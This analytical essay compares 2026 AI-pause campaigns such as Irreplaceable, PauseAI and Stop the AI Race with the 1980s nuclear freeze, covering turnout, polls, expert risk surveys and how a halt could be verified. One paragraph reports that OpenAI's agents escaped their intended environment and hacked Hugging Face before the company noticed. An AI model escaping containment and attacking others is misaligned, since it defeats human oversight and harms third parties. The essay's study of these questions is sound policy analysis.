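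The organizers could easily have modeled their campaign on the climate movement. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that called the October protests, has several climate activists among its founders, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), and the Sunrise Movement is one of its partners. Yet its website shows antinuclear marchers. The best argument for that choice is about who can act on each danger.

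### Who can reduce each danger

Carbon dioxide comes from billions of people's cars, furnaces and power stations, so anyone who burns less fuel reduces the danger a little. The average American causes about 14 tonnes of emissions a year. If ten million Americans each cut theirs by a tenth, yearly world emissions of roughly 38 billion tonnes would fall by 14 million tonnes, or about 0.04 percent. That is tiny, but it helps even if nobody else agrees to it and governments do nothing.

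If ten million Americans had built fallout shelters in 1983, the chance of nuclear war would have stayed about the same. Shelters might have saved some owners' lives after a small attack, but only governments could prevent the attack.

Advanced AI is much more like the second case. A few companies train the most powerful models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips for training runs, TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML. Households take part only as customers. If ten million people canceled a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, the companies would lose $2.4 billion a year, while the largest technology firms are spending hundreds of billions on data centers. A boycott of one company would also send some of its customers to the others.

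Climate campaigners sometimes worry that private habits will replace political action. Someone who has sold her car may feel that she has done her share and skip the hearing on a new power station. But an easy first step may also lead to harder ones, as Sandman and Valenti argued about petitions. In the 1980s, the closest equivalent to such a habit was the shelter, which physicians attacked for making nuclear war look survivable. AI campaigners have less reason to worry about this distraction because they can suggest so few private actions.

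| | Climate change | Nuclear war in the 1980s | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reduce the danger | Governments, companies and, slightly, everyone who burns fuel | Two governments and their allies | A few AI companies, their chip suppliers and the governments over them |
| What a household can do alone | Drive, fly and heat less | Nothing to prevent a war | Cancel a subscription |
| What ten million people achieve that way | About 0.04 percent less carbon dioxide | No change in the chance of war | About $2.4 billion a year less revenue |
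| How a private remedy could distract | People feel they have done their share | Shelters make war look survivable | Quitting a chatbot feels like an answer |

Even people inside the AI companies seem to doubt that they can act alone. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. These employees have far more influence over AI than a household does, since they could refuse to do the work. If they still want the government to act, an ordinary reader of their letter will probably conclude that canceling a subscription won't achieve much.

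The nuclear case is the closer guide for a campaigner deciding what to ask of an audience. Like Forsberg in 1979, she has to find a public action that people believe will work. Capelouto (2026), in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, compared the two dangers more broadly and found parallels between the nuclear and AI debates in old newspapers, but also limits to the analogy. According to Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026, urged governments to halt both arms races and called on the public to mobilize.

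### "Freeze AI Now"

Lovely's main lesson from the freeze is the value of a simple, ambitious and bilateral demand. He quotes Forsberg's view that most people avoid campaigns against single weapons because these involve technical arguments and one-sided measures. On that reasoning, an AI campaign should avoid disputes about particular models or testing thresholds and ask for a halt that anyone can picture. He also admires the breadth of the coalition, which included retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labor unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. He credits Reagan's militarism with uniting these groups by alarming them all.

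Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. It wants "a say" for ordinary Americans in how and where AI gets used, "a stake" in the economy that results, and "a slowdown", by which it means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. Only the slowdown is aimed at AI catastrophe. Nuclear freeze campaigners also promised money for human needs and tax cuts, but that money was to come from the freeze itself. Irreplaceable's three aims could be met separately. For example, Congress could give workers a stake in AI without slowing it.

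Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the October protest, relies on warnings from people inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks it "might kill everyone". The page also cites Anthropic's chief executive saying that developers must slow the pace of improvement, and OpenAI's saying that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. These warnings are unusually credible because the speakers earn their living from AI. The physicians who warned of nuclear war in 1982 knew a great deal about burns but were not building the missiles.

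The remedy was less developed. Irreplaceable told visitors to sign the demand and walk out on Tuesday, October 20. A later version of the page asked them to find a nearby walkout or host one, and 19 of the 22 sites it listed were universities. The freeze had spread through town meetings and churches, where people of all ages already gathered.

Irreplaceable's page offers the 1982 rally as evidence that protest works. It says experts called the freeze naive, but the two superpowers "stepped back from the brink" after a million people rallied in Central Park. The page leaves out that new American missiles reached Europe the following year and that the treaty came only in 1987, under a new Soviet leader. It also says that the marchers "walked out in 1982", but the rally fell on a Saturday, so few of them had to leave work or school, as many people would for a walkout on a Tuesday.

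Telling the story this way makes sense because fear appeals work better when people hear that the recommended action is effective, and in this story a million people changed history. But an exaggerated story could discourage people later. A student who walked out in October expecting Washington to step back would not have seen that happen by December, and might reasonably conclude that walking out doesn't work.

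Irreplaceable does have a slower plan. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* goes year by year:

- 2026: build a base from people who are already angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children.
- 2027: form a coalition that runs from parents, nurses and religious leaders to unions and climate groups, and agree on a federal agenda.
- 2028: press every politician in the presidential election year to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown.
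- 2029: push a new president and Congress to legislate within a hundred days.
- 2030: have binding rules in force by January 1.

This order is close to the freeze campaign's plan to organize locally for several years before going to Congress. Kennedy and Markey upset that schedule in early 1982, and a politician looking for a popular cause could do the same to Irreplaceable. This has arguably started, since Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

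The schedule also fits poorly with some of the warnings. If Hubinger's 10 percent is spread evenly over ten years, the risk is about 1 percent a year, or roughly 3 percent between the walkout and January 2030, so the rules would very probably arrive in time. But Irreplaceable's sign-up page, *Does This AI Researcher’s Warning Worry You?* (2026), quotes an Anthropic researcher who, asked whether AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, called the prospect "frighteningly real". A reader who takes that literally will notice that the laws are due at about the time the catastrophe could happen.

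The plan differs most from Forsberg's design in covering only one country. It ends in federal legislation, and none of its steps requires China to stop as well. Forsberg proposed a bilateral halt, so her supporters could answer the charge that they would leave the United States weaker. An AI campaign that asks only Congress to act will face the same charge without that answer.

The name "freeze" also has drawbacks. On November 30, Semafor reported on a new campaign by a group "seeking to freeze AI development". The next day, Rothman (2026) attacked the choice of model in a *National Review* article, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalling that Charles Krauthammer had called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Whether Krauthammer was right depends on what ended the arms race, which historians dispute, but Rothman's response matters for persuasion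 either way. In 1982, volunteers could present the freeze to Reagan voters who had never heard of it, and many supported it. Conservatives who believe that Reagan won by refusing the freeze will now associate the word with a mistake.

Irreplaceable's partners don't help much with those voters. By October there were 22, mostly progressive groups, and none was a church or denomination. Lovely himself notes the historian Henry Maar's judgment that religious groups were the freeze's most significant backers. A broader coalition has signed a petition together, which is much easier than running a local campaign together. Signers of the October 2025 petition against superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds, included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

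### Other campaigns for a pause

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI wants a worldwide pause on advanced general-purpose AI, and *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes its mission as creating a global constituency with enough political will to obtain one. Supporters join local groups, lobby and protest. Members dislike the label "anti-AI", and one commenter on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* said most of them consider themselves techno-optimists.

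PauseAI's most original idea is to stop AI through its suppliers. The nuclear freeze needed both Washington and Moscow to agree, but PauseAI argues that the whole AI industry would stop if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML did. A Dutch supporter could therefore press her own government about ASML, a Dutch company, without waiting for the United States or China. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, also wants campaigners to "target the chips". Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, one of Irreplaceable's partners. PauseAI overstates its case, because AI companies could go on training models with the chips they already have. Cutting off new chips would still prevent the growth in computing power they are counting on.

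Stop the AI Race has the demand most like Forsberg's. Its supporters want each major company to halt work on its most advanced systems if all the other leading labs halt at the same time, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). This answers the objection that a company that stops alone will only fall behind. It also asks less of a chief executive than an unconditional pause does, since she can make the promise today and change nothing until her rivals promise too. Members of QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using ChatGPT, joined the group's San Francisco protest in March 2026.

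Some campaigns ask only for a signature. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and online creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total are promoting it. The Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and signers give a postal code so that their signatures reach their own representatives. This is a small improvement on the letters *Parade* offered to send to Reagan and Andropov, because representatives have a reason to care about their constituents.

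WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. The petition's six demands also cover legal liability and AI as a common good. Forsberg thought that mixing demands of different sizes confused the public. Pull The Plug's *About Us* instead proposes that the British government fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

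| Campaign | What it asks for | Who would have to act | What a supporter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable | "Freeze AI Now", then federal rules by 2030 | Congress and the president | Sign, walk out or host a walkout |
| PauseAI | A worldwide pause on advanced AI | Governments, or one key chip supplier | Join a local group, lobby, protest |
| Stop the AI Race | A halt by all leading labs at once | AI companies | March |
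| Team Human | A global slowdown by international agreement | Governments | Sign and send the signature to a representative |
| WeMove Europe | A pause until evaluators find AI safe | The EU and its member states | Sign |
| Pull The Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | The British government | Demonstrate, campaign at universities, donate |

A few activists wanted to go further than marching. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes how two people who met through PauseAI, which does not allow direct action, started Stop AI to use it. In April 2026, police accused a 20-year-old man of trying to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had been active on PauseAI's online chat server. Fortune reported that both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. We can learn very little from one case about how warnings affect people, but it gave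 both organizations a strong reason to offer frightened newcomers something peaceful to do.

### How many people turned up

| Event | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze rally, New York, June 1982 | 750,000 to 1 million |
| March for AI Safety, London, February 2026 | 300 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, September 2026 | Two dozen |
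| Freeze AI walkout, OpenAI's office, October 2026 | Two dozen |
| Freeze AI walkout, SUNY Purchase, October 2026 | Dozens |

The London figure comes from *One year of PauseAI UK*, which called the march the largest protest ever focused exclusively on AI risks. Torrez (2026) counted the September protesters in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) covered the students at SUNY Purchase. If the 50 or so walkout sites averaged 50 people, about 2,500 took part nationwide, perhaps one for every 300 to 400 at the 1982 rally.

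That comparison is unfair to Irreplaceable, which was two months old. Two months after Forsberg published her Call, her campaign had nothing like a national protest. The comparison is fairer to PauseAI, because the London march came 33 months after the group began and the New York rally came 26 months after the Call.

AI campaigners have enough money to follow the freeze's example. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, paid for an $8 million American advertising campaign in favor of AI regulation. The national freeze office spent about $40,000 in its first year, which is less than $150,000 in today's money. Advertising can raise support quickly, but it can't replace a volunteer who collects ten signatures and learns which of those neighbors will do more than sign.

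### Data centers on the ballot

The closest parallel to the freeze referendums was the set of local votes on AI data centers on November 3, 2026. Before the election, Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) counted measures in at least 44 municipalities, including bans, moratoriums and limits on energy and water use. Afterwards, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted 41 measures, also in 10 states, and 40 went against the industry. Gage's count may be lower because it was made only three days after the election. Either way, the win rate was higher than the freeze's 25 out of 28 in November 1982.

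These votes also had more direct force than the freeze referendums, which blocked no weapons, because a town that bans data centers won't have one. The response efficacy is excellent for someone worried about noise, water or electric bills, but poor for someone worried about extinction. A company that loses one site can build in another town, and 41 is a very small share of the thousands of places it could choose from. Local bans slow AI overall only if enough places adopt them to make sites scarce.

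Data center ballot measures can give AI campaigners the kind of early, visible win that kept freeze volunteers going, but the people they recruit this way may support a different cause. At the October walkout in San Francisco, some signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Krueger argues that the midterms weren't really about data centers and that voters want a pause on AI itself. The results can't show whether this is true, because the measures concerned land, water and power. The 1982 ballot question stated the freeze campaign's actual demand, and even then Kehler thought that people kept the freeze separate from their choice of president.

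Campaigners also spent heavily on candidates. Gage reports that groups favoring AI safety or opposing the AI industry spent $44.4 million on the midterms, against $27.9 million from the industry's side. Two of those groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, set out to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. How much this shows about the groups' influence depends on how they chose their targets. If each candidate had an even chance without the groups' spending, all 11 would lose about once in 2,000 tries. If the groups picked candidates who already had a 90 percent chance of losing, all 11 would lose nearly a third of the time.

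Politicians will remember the election record, whatever the money achieved. A month before the election, Guardrails Action warned candidates in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The freeze campaign's political committee staked its success on Mondale in 1984, and he lost. Targeting individual candidates avoids that risk.

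### What the public thinks, and what nobody has tested

Opinion polls have found for several years that more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it. In NBC's exit poll for the 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, a figure Gage also reports. Because the figure combines two subjects, it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of catastrophe and how many of their electric bills, or what they wanted done.

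A question about what influenced someone's vote doesn't measure political efficacy, the belief that citizens can affect political outcomes. In 1983, most Americans were frightened of nuclear war and favored a mutual freeze, but few thought citizens could prevent a war. A poll on AI that asked only about worry and support for a slowdown could find large majorities for both and miss a similar sense of powerlessness. It would also be useful to ask whether people think they or their neighbors could affect how fast companies build AI.

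Some questions that campaigners call polls don't measure public opinion. On the Irreplaceable sign-up page, visitors read the "frighteningly real" quotation and then answer whether hearing it makes them more worried about where AI is headed. The people who answer have chosen to click, and they have just read a frightening statement. On September 22, 2026, the page showed 122 signers against a goal of 5,000. As a fear appeal, the page presents a threat but asks readers only to report their fear or add a comment.

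Hardly any experiments have tested whether messages about AI catastrophe work better when they convince people that they can do something about it. Campaigners rely mostly on research about health messages, but fear appeals had much smaller effects on environmental and social problems, so the benefit for AI could be small too.

Campaigners could test whether citing a past success helps. Team Human could show half its visitors the present warning and the other half the same warning with a paragraph on a past campaign that changed government policy. If 5 percent of the first group signed and 7 percent of the second, about 2,200 visitors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, a small number next to the roughly 300 million subscribers its creators advertise. A better version would also follow signers for a month and count how many contacted a representative, since *The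 Day After* raised people's intentions more than their actions. It could also include a group that saw a stronger claim, such as "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", to find out whether exaggeration gets more signatures and whether those signers stay active.

### The 20 to 40 percent estimate

People who argue that AI protest is worthwhile can cite *Efficacy of AI activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It estimates that protest had 20 to 40 percent influence on Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze and 5 to 15 percent on the international treaties that followed. Its estimates for other cases include 30 to 60 percent for the cancellation of the SCOPEx geoengineering experiment, 40 to 70 percent for changes to British climate policy in 2019, and 1 to 15 percent for Sweden's decision in the late 1960s not to build nuclear weapons.

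The author chose cases that resembled restraint on AI in what drove the technology and why people wanted to hold it back, then spent two to five hours researching the history of each of six. The author calls this research shallow and describes the influence as "counterfactual", which suggests that the percentages are the chance that the outcome would not have happened without protest. They are one person's judgments rather than the product of a formula or data set, and the width of the ranges reflects how unsure the author felt.

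The description of the outcome is a bigger problem than the hours. Reagan softened his language and started talks, but he never moved towards a freeze, and none took place. Protest probably did more than anything else to bring about the changes he did make, so 20 to 40 percent looks too low for them. The 5 to 15 percent for the treaties is easier to defend, given how much depended on Gorbachev and on the missiles already in Europe.

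AI campaigners should mostly use the lower figure. A president who speaks more gently about AI doesn't slow it down, and neither do years of talks without an agreement. If the aim is a binding halt, the relevant precedent is the treaty. Both figures are also for a movement that had already brought close to a million people to Central Park. If an AI movement has a one-in-five chance of ever getting that big, and protest on that scale has a 10 percent chance of deciding whether there is an agreement, the combined chance is 2 percent. The one in five is invented, but any honest estimate has to include the chance of the movement growing that large. A 2 percent chance could still be well worth the effort if the danger is as large as Hubinger thinks.

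The cases in the post's findings are also ones in which governments or scientists held a technology back. They can show that protest sometimes helps, but not how often it fails. An estimate of the overall odds would also have to count protests against technologies that went ahead anyway.

The author was not optimistic about AI, writing in reply to a comment that few elite political allies supported a pause. For now, the author thought, protest could more plausibly raise awareness and widen the range of policies people were willing to discuss. *Go mobilize*, a 2023 study of protests against genetically modified crops, also judged that the lack of allies outweighed the reasons for hope. Support has grown somewhat since. By the autumn of 2026 there was a bill in Congress, a letter from more than 1,100 industry employees, and a public statement from a leading lab's chief executive that the pace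 had to slow. The freeze had the support of Kennedy and Hatfield two years after the Call and accepted their help, which also brought trouble.

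## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Even with more allies in Congress, AI campaigners would lack three advantages that the freeze's volunteers had. In 1982 the volunteers' neighbors already knew what a nuclear bomb did to a city, had no personal use for the weapons, and could name the two governments that owned nearly all of them. AI differs on each point, which makes it harder to convince people that the danger is real, that a halt would reduce it, and that governments could agree on one. AI campaigners also have some advantages the freeze lacked, mainly in local and state politics.

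### Whether experts agree on the danger

Americans in the early 1980s disagreed about how likely a nuclear war was, but most thought they would die if one happened, because Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do. By contrast, even experts disagree about how AI will turn out. This weakens belief in the threat, because anyone who doubts a warning can easily find a scientist who doubts it too.

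A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent ranging from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Campaigners and their opponents can therefore cite very different figures from the same survey without misquoting it.

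Researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Their summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". Both surveys could be right, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well name a more immediate harm when asked an open question.

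Researchers who disagree about the odds of catastrophe can still agree on what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Even the median estimate of 5 percent is a far higher risk than a regulator would accept from a power station.

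Many Americans already fear AI, even though experts disagree about the risk. In an October 2025 poll, 53 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

Cashing out a retirement account is too strict a test of whether people mean what they say about the danger of AI. *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026), a cybersecurity specialist's response to the warnings, proposed the test, and Sandman made much the same point in 1984 about parents who kept saving for college. Someone who puts the chance of dying from AI within ten years at 10 percent still has a 90 percent chance of needing their retirement savings, and the US government charges a 10 percent penalty, plus income tax, on most early withdrawals.

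Kauk also put the survey question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and most answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. People who ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is will probably get a number in that range, and may take it for a consensus that human experts don't share. Kauk thinks the answers mostly reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

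The danger is also hard to picture. Many researchers worry most about AI systems that design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about where this would lead. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford security research center, compares AI to nuclear winter, whose effects spread through global systems in uncertain ways, rather than to a nuclear attack. Sagan explained nuclear winter in a Sunday supplement, but his readers could already imagine the bombs that would cause it.

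This difference is smaller than it looks, because most people's picture of nuclear war was also vague, and AI now has some concrete incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't notice until after the FBI knew, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Campaigners can cite this as a case of AI slipping out of human control. It is still much weaker evidence than Hiroshima, where people died in the way that others later feared, because the hack was only one step towards the harm that AI campaigners warn about.

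### Warnings from the people building it

In 1983 the Pentagon had an interest in frightening Americans about Soviet weapons but not about its own. AI companies do frighten people about their own products, which gives skeptics a reason to dismiss the threat. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the AI industry itself has imposed. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks executives want to make their software sound more capable than it is and to scare lawmakers.

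The physicians who warned about nuclear war were easier to trust than AI insiders because they had nothing to sell. The best reply is that some AI insiders have given warnings against their own interests. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a thread quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that executives were more fearful in private than in the press. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His statement includes OpenAI, so it seems unlikely to be marketing.

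Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is close to the audience for *The Day After*, but a view can last a second and one person can be counted more than once.

None of this would satisfy a skeptic who thinks the warnings are sincere but mistaken, as Bode thinks some engineers' warnings are. Campaigners could answer that skeptic better with experts who have never worked for an AI company.

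### A product people want to keep

A nuclear freeze would have taken away nothing that most Americans used, and Forsberg promised that it would save money. A halt in AI would affect a technology that more than a billion people use, and in the October 2025 poll 85 percent of Americans who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Unlike voters in 1982, AI users gain from carrying on as before, and in protection motivation theory such gains are a reason not to act.

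Stopping work on more powerful models would still leave people with the ones they have. A Semafor columnist argued that current AI would drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. The public seems to want something like this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it and were optimistic about its scientific advances.

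That optimism is also the main difficulty, because a patient who hopes a better model will help to cure her disease has a strong personal reason to oppose any delay. Nobody had a comparable reason to want more warheads. The Semafor columnist wondered whether campaigners would do better with a hopeful message about prosperity than with fear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants a slowdown, already makes part of that case by saying that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoid its risks.

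Supporters of the freeze could also say that both sides already had enough weapons, so a few hidden missiles would gain a cheater almost nothing. With AI, there is no obvious point at which more capability stops being an advantage. A company that secretly built a system good at AI research could use it to build a better one, and its lead would grow.

One reply is that having enough weapons didn't stop the superpowers from building more. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 40,000 warheads. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, offers a stronger reply in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower every government, including the one that built it.

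His argument works only for people who already think that nobody could control such a system. Anyone who expects to control it sees an enormous prize. Support for a halt therefore depends more heavily on belief in the threat than support for the freeze did. A voter who thought nuclear war unlikely could still back the freeze to save money.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

The freeze campaign relied heavily on the word "verifiable," even though the government could count missiles much more easily than it could monitor factories. An AI halt would mostly involve things that are hard to monitor, as the factories were. If voters think that China or a rival company could cheat undetected, they have little reason to believe that a halt would work.

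Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Miotti points out that data centers for advanced AI use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model and would monitor the chips. Inspectors would look for any group of chips large enough to break the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to find such groups, including chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls.

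Satellite images can show that a data center exists, but they may not show whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions, so inspectors would need access to the site or the chips. A nuclear freeze would have been easier to verify in this respect, because under a complete halt a single new missile would have shown a violation.

A ban on new data centers would have some of the nuclear freeze's advantage in verification, because a new building is about as easy to see as a new missile. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed such a ban in the United States. But under a ban, existing chips could still train new models. The ban would also block data centers that only run today's products, so the rule that is easiest to check would also burden users the most.

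Training also depends on algorithms and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover all three, because progress in one can make up for limits on another. It lists 28 possible ways to check that researchers have stopped forbidden work, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready to use, and some may prove undesirable.

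| What a halt could cover | How inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Existing chips can still train models |
| Large training runs | Chip tracking, on-site inspections | Hard to tell from ordinary use without access |
| Research on better algorithms | Whistleblowers, warrants, code reviews | Leaves little physical trace |
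| Models anyone can already download | No practical way | Copies are everywhere |

An invented example shows why the research matters. Suppose the most powerful permitted model took 100,000 chips 100 days to train. A cheater with 1,000 hidden chips would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to match it. If chips improved by 40 percent a year, a cheater who started three years into the halt with 1,000 new chips would need 10 years. If better chips and algorithms together made each chip four times as productive every year, that cheater would need about five months.

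*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models a related problem in an AI pause between two rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret effort catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's calibration, it lasts until about month 25 if both sides also do matched and verified safety research, and until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These durations depend on the model's assumptions, but they are much shorter than the life of the 1987 missile treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

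Some critics object to the monitoring itself. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier AI training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). That overstates the surveillance needed for proposals that track only large stocks of specialized chips. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer chips, though it leaves open whether people could use them to cheat. Hodak's objection applies better to limits on research, where the enforcement tools include search warrants.

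The July letter from the companies' own staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress. An AI campaigner therefore can't honestly promise a verifiable halt today, but she can reasonably say that verification often improves once governments want an agreement. Moscow, for example, resisted on-site inspections for decades before accepting them in the 1987 treaty.

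### More than two governments

The United States and the Soviet Union owned their weapons, so two leaders could agree to stop building them. Private companies in several countries build AI, and some publish their models for anyone to download. This weakens the last link, government response, because officials who want a halt need many more parties to cooperate.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a conservative case against an AI treaty, argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't work, since the number of nuclear-armed countries rose from five to nine. It also argues that the most dangerous AI tools have already spread, and that Chinese hackers have used a freely available model against Taiwanese government websites.

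Four countries have become nuclear powers in more than half a century, fewer than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Free Beacon credits American promises to defend allies, which made it safe for them to go without nuclear weapons of their own. If that is right, an AI agreement needs an equivalent promise. The United States could offer its allies access to American models, but the Trump administration has already used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

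It is true that no treaty can recall released models, but a halt would apply to the next generation of systems, and most warnings about extinction are about those systems. Some companies also matter more than others, since governments could reach most AI companies through the few firms that supply their chips.

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, more than 80 percent expected AI governance to be fragmented by 2035, and only 5 percent thought that domestic institutions would keep up. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The Semafor columnist thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale". Kokotajlo accepts that the plan's audience probably won't listen, but told Axios that recommending what would be good is still worthwhile (*New warning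 calls for slowing race to superintelligence*).

President Trump resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it, much as Reagan said a freeze would favor Moscow. His case may persuade fewer people than Reagan's did. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said that about competing with China. Gan's model also weakens his argument. In the model, a country that is behind gains partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

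Time is a harder problem for the comparison. Seven years and eight months passed between Forsberg's Call and the missile treaty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow about 9,000-fold over the same period. Money and electricity would surely run short before then, but capacity would still grow nearly 60-fold in the 41 months between Irreplaceable's launch and its deadline for federal rules.

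Governments can move faster after a shock. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, although they had already been negotiating for years. The Trump administration also changed course on AI within months, but its response was weak. In June 2026 the president signed an order for government reviews of frontier models before release, though according to Small Wars Journal (2026) the reviews were voluntary and lasted only 30 days.

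### Planning for the day after

Whether AI campaigners can borrow the physicians' argument that only prevention works depends on which disaster they have in mind.

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that it runs such exercises to prepare and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

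The plans Curi describes are mostly about politics. The AI companies expect the public and Congress to turn against them, and are hurrying to educate lawmakers and shape the laws that follow. FEMA's plans in the 1980s were unrealistic, but they dealt with food, shelter and survival.

A cyberattack does have the equivalent of a medical response. A hospital can patch its software, keep backups and practice working without computers, just as shelter and rescue would save many lives after a single nuclear explosion. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks, which said that organizations had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Lee complained that when Sanders invited AI experts to brief senators in September, nobody from cybersecurity or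 incident response was in the room.

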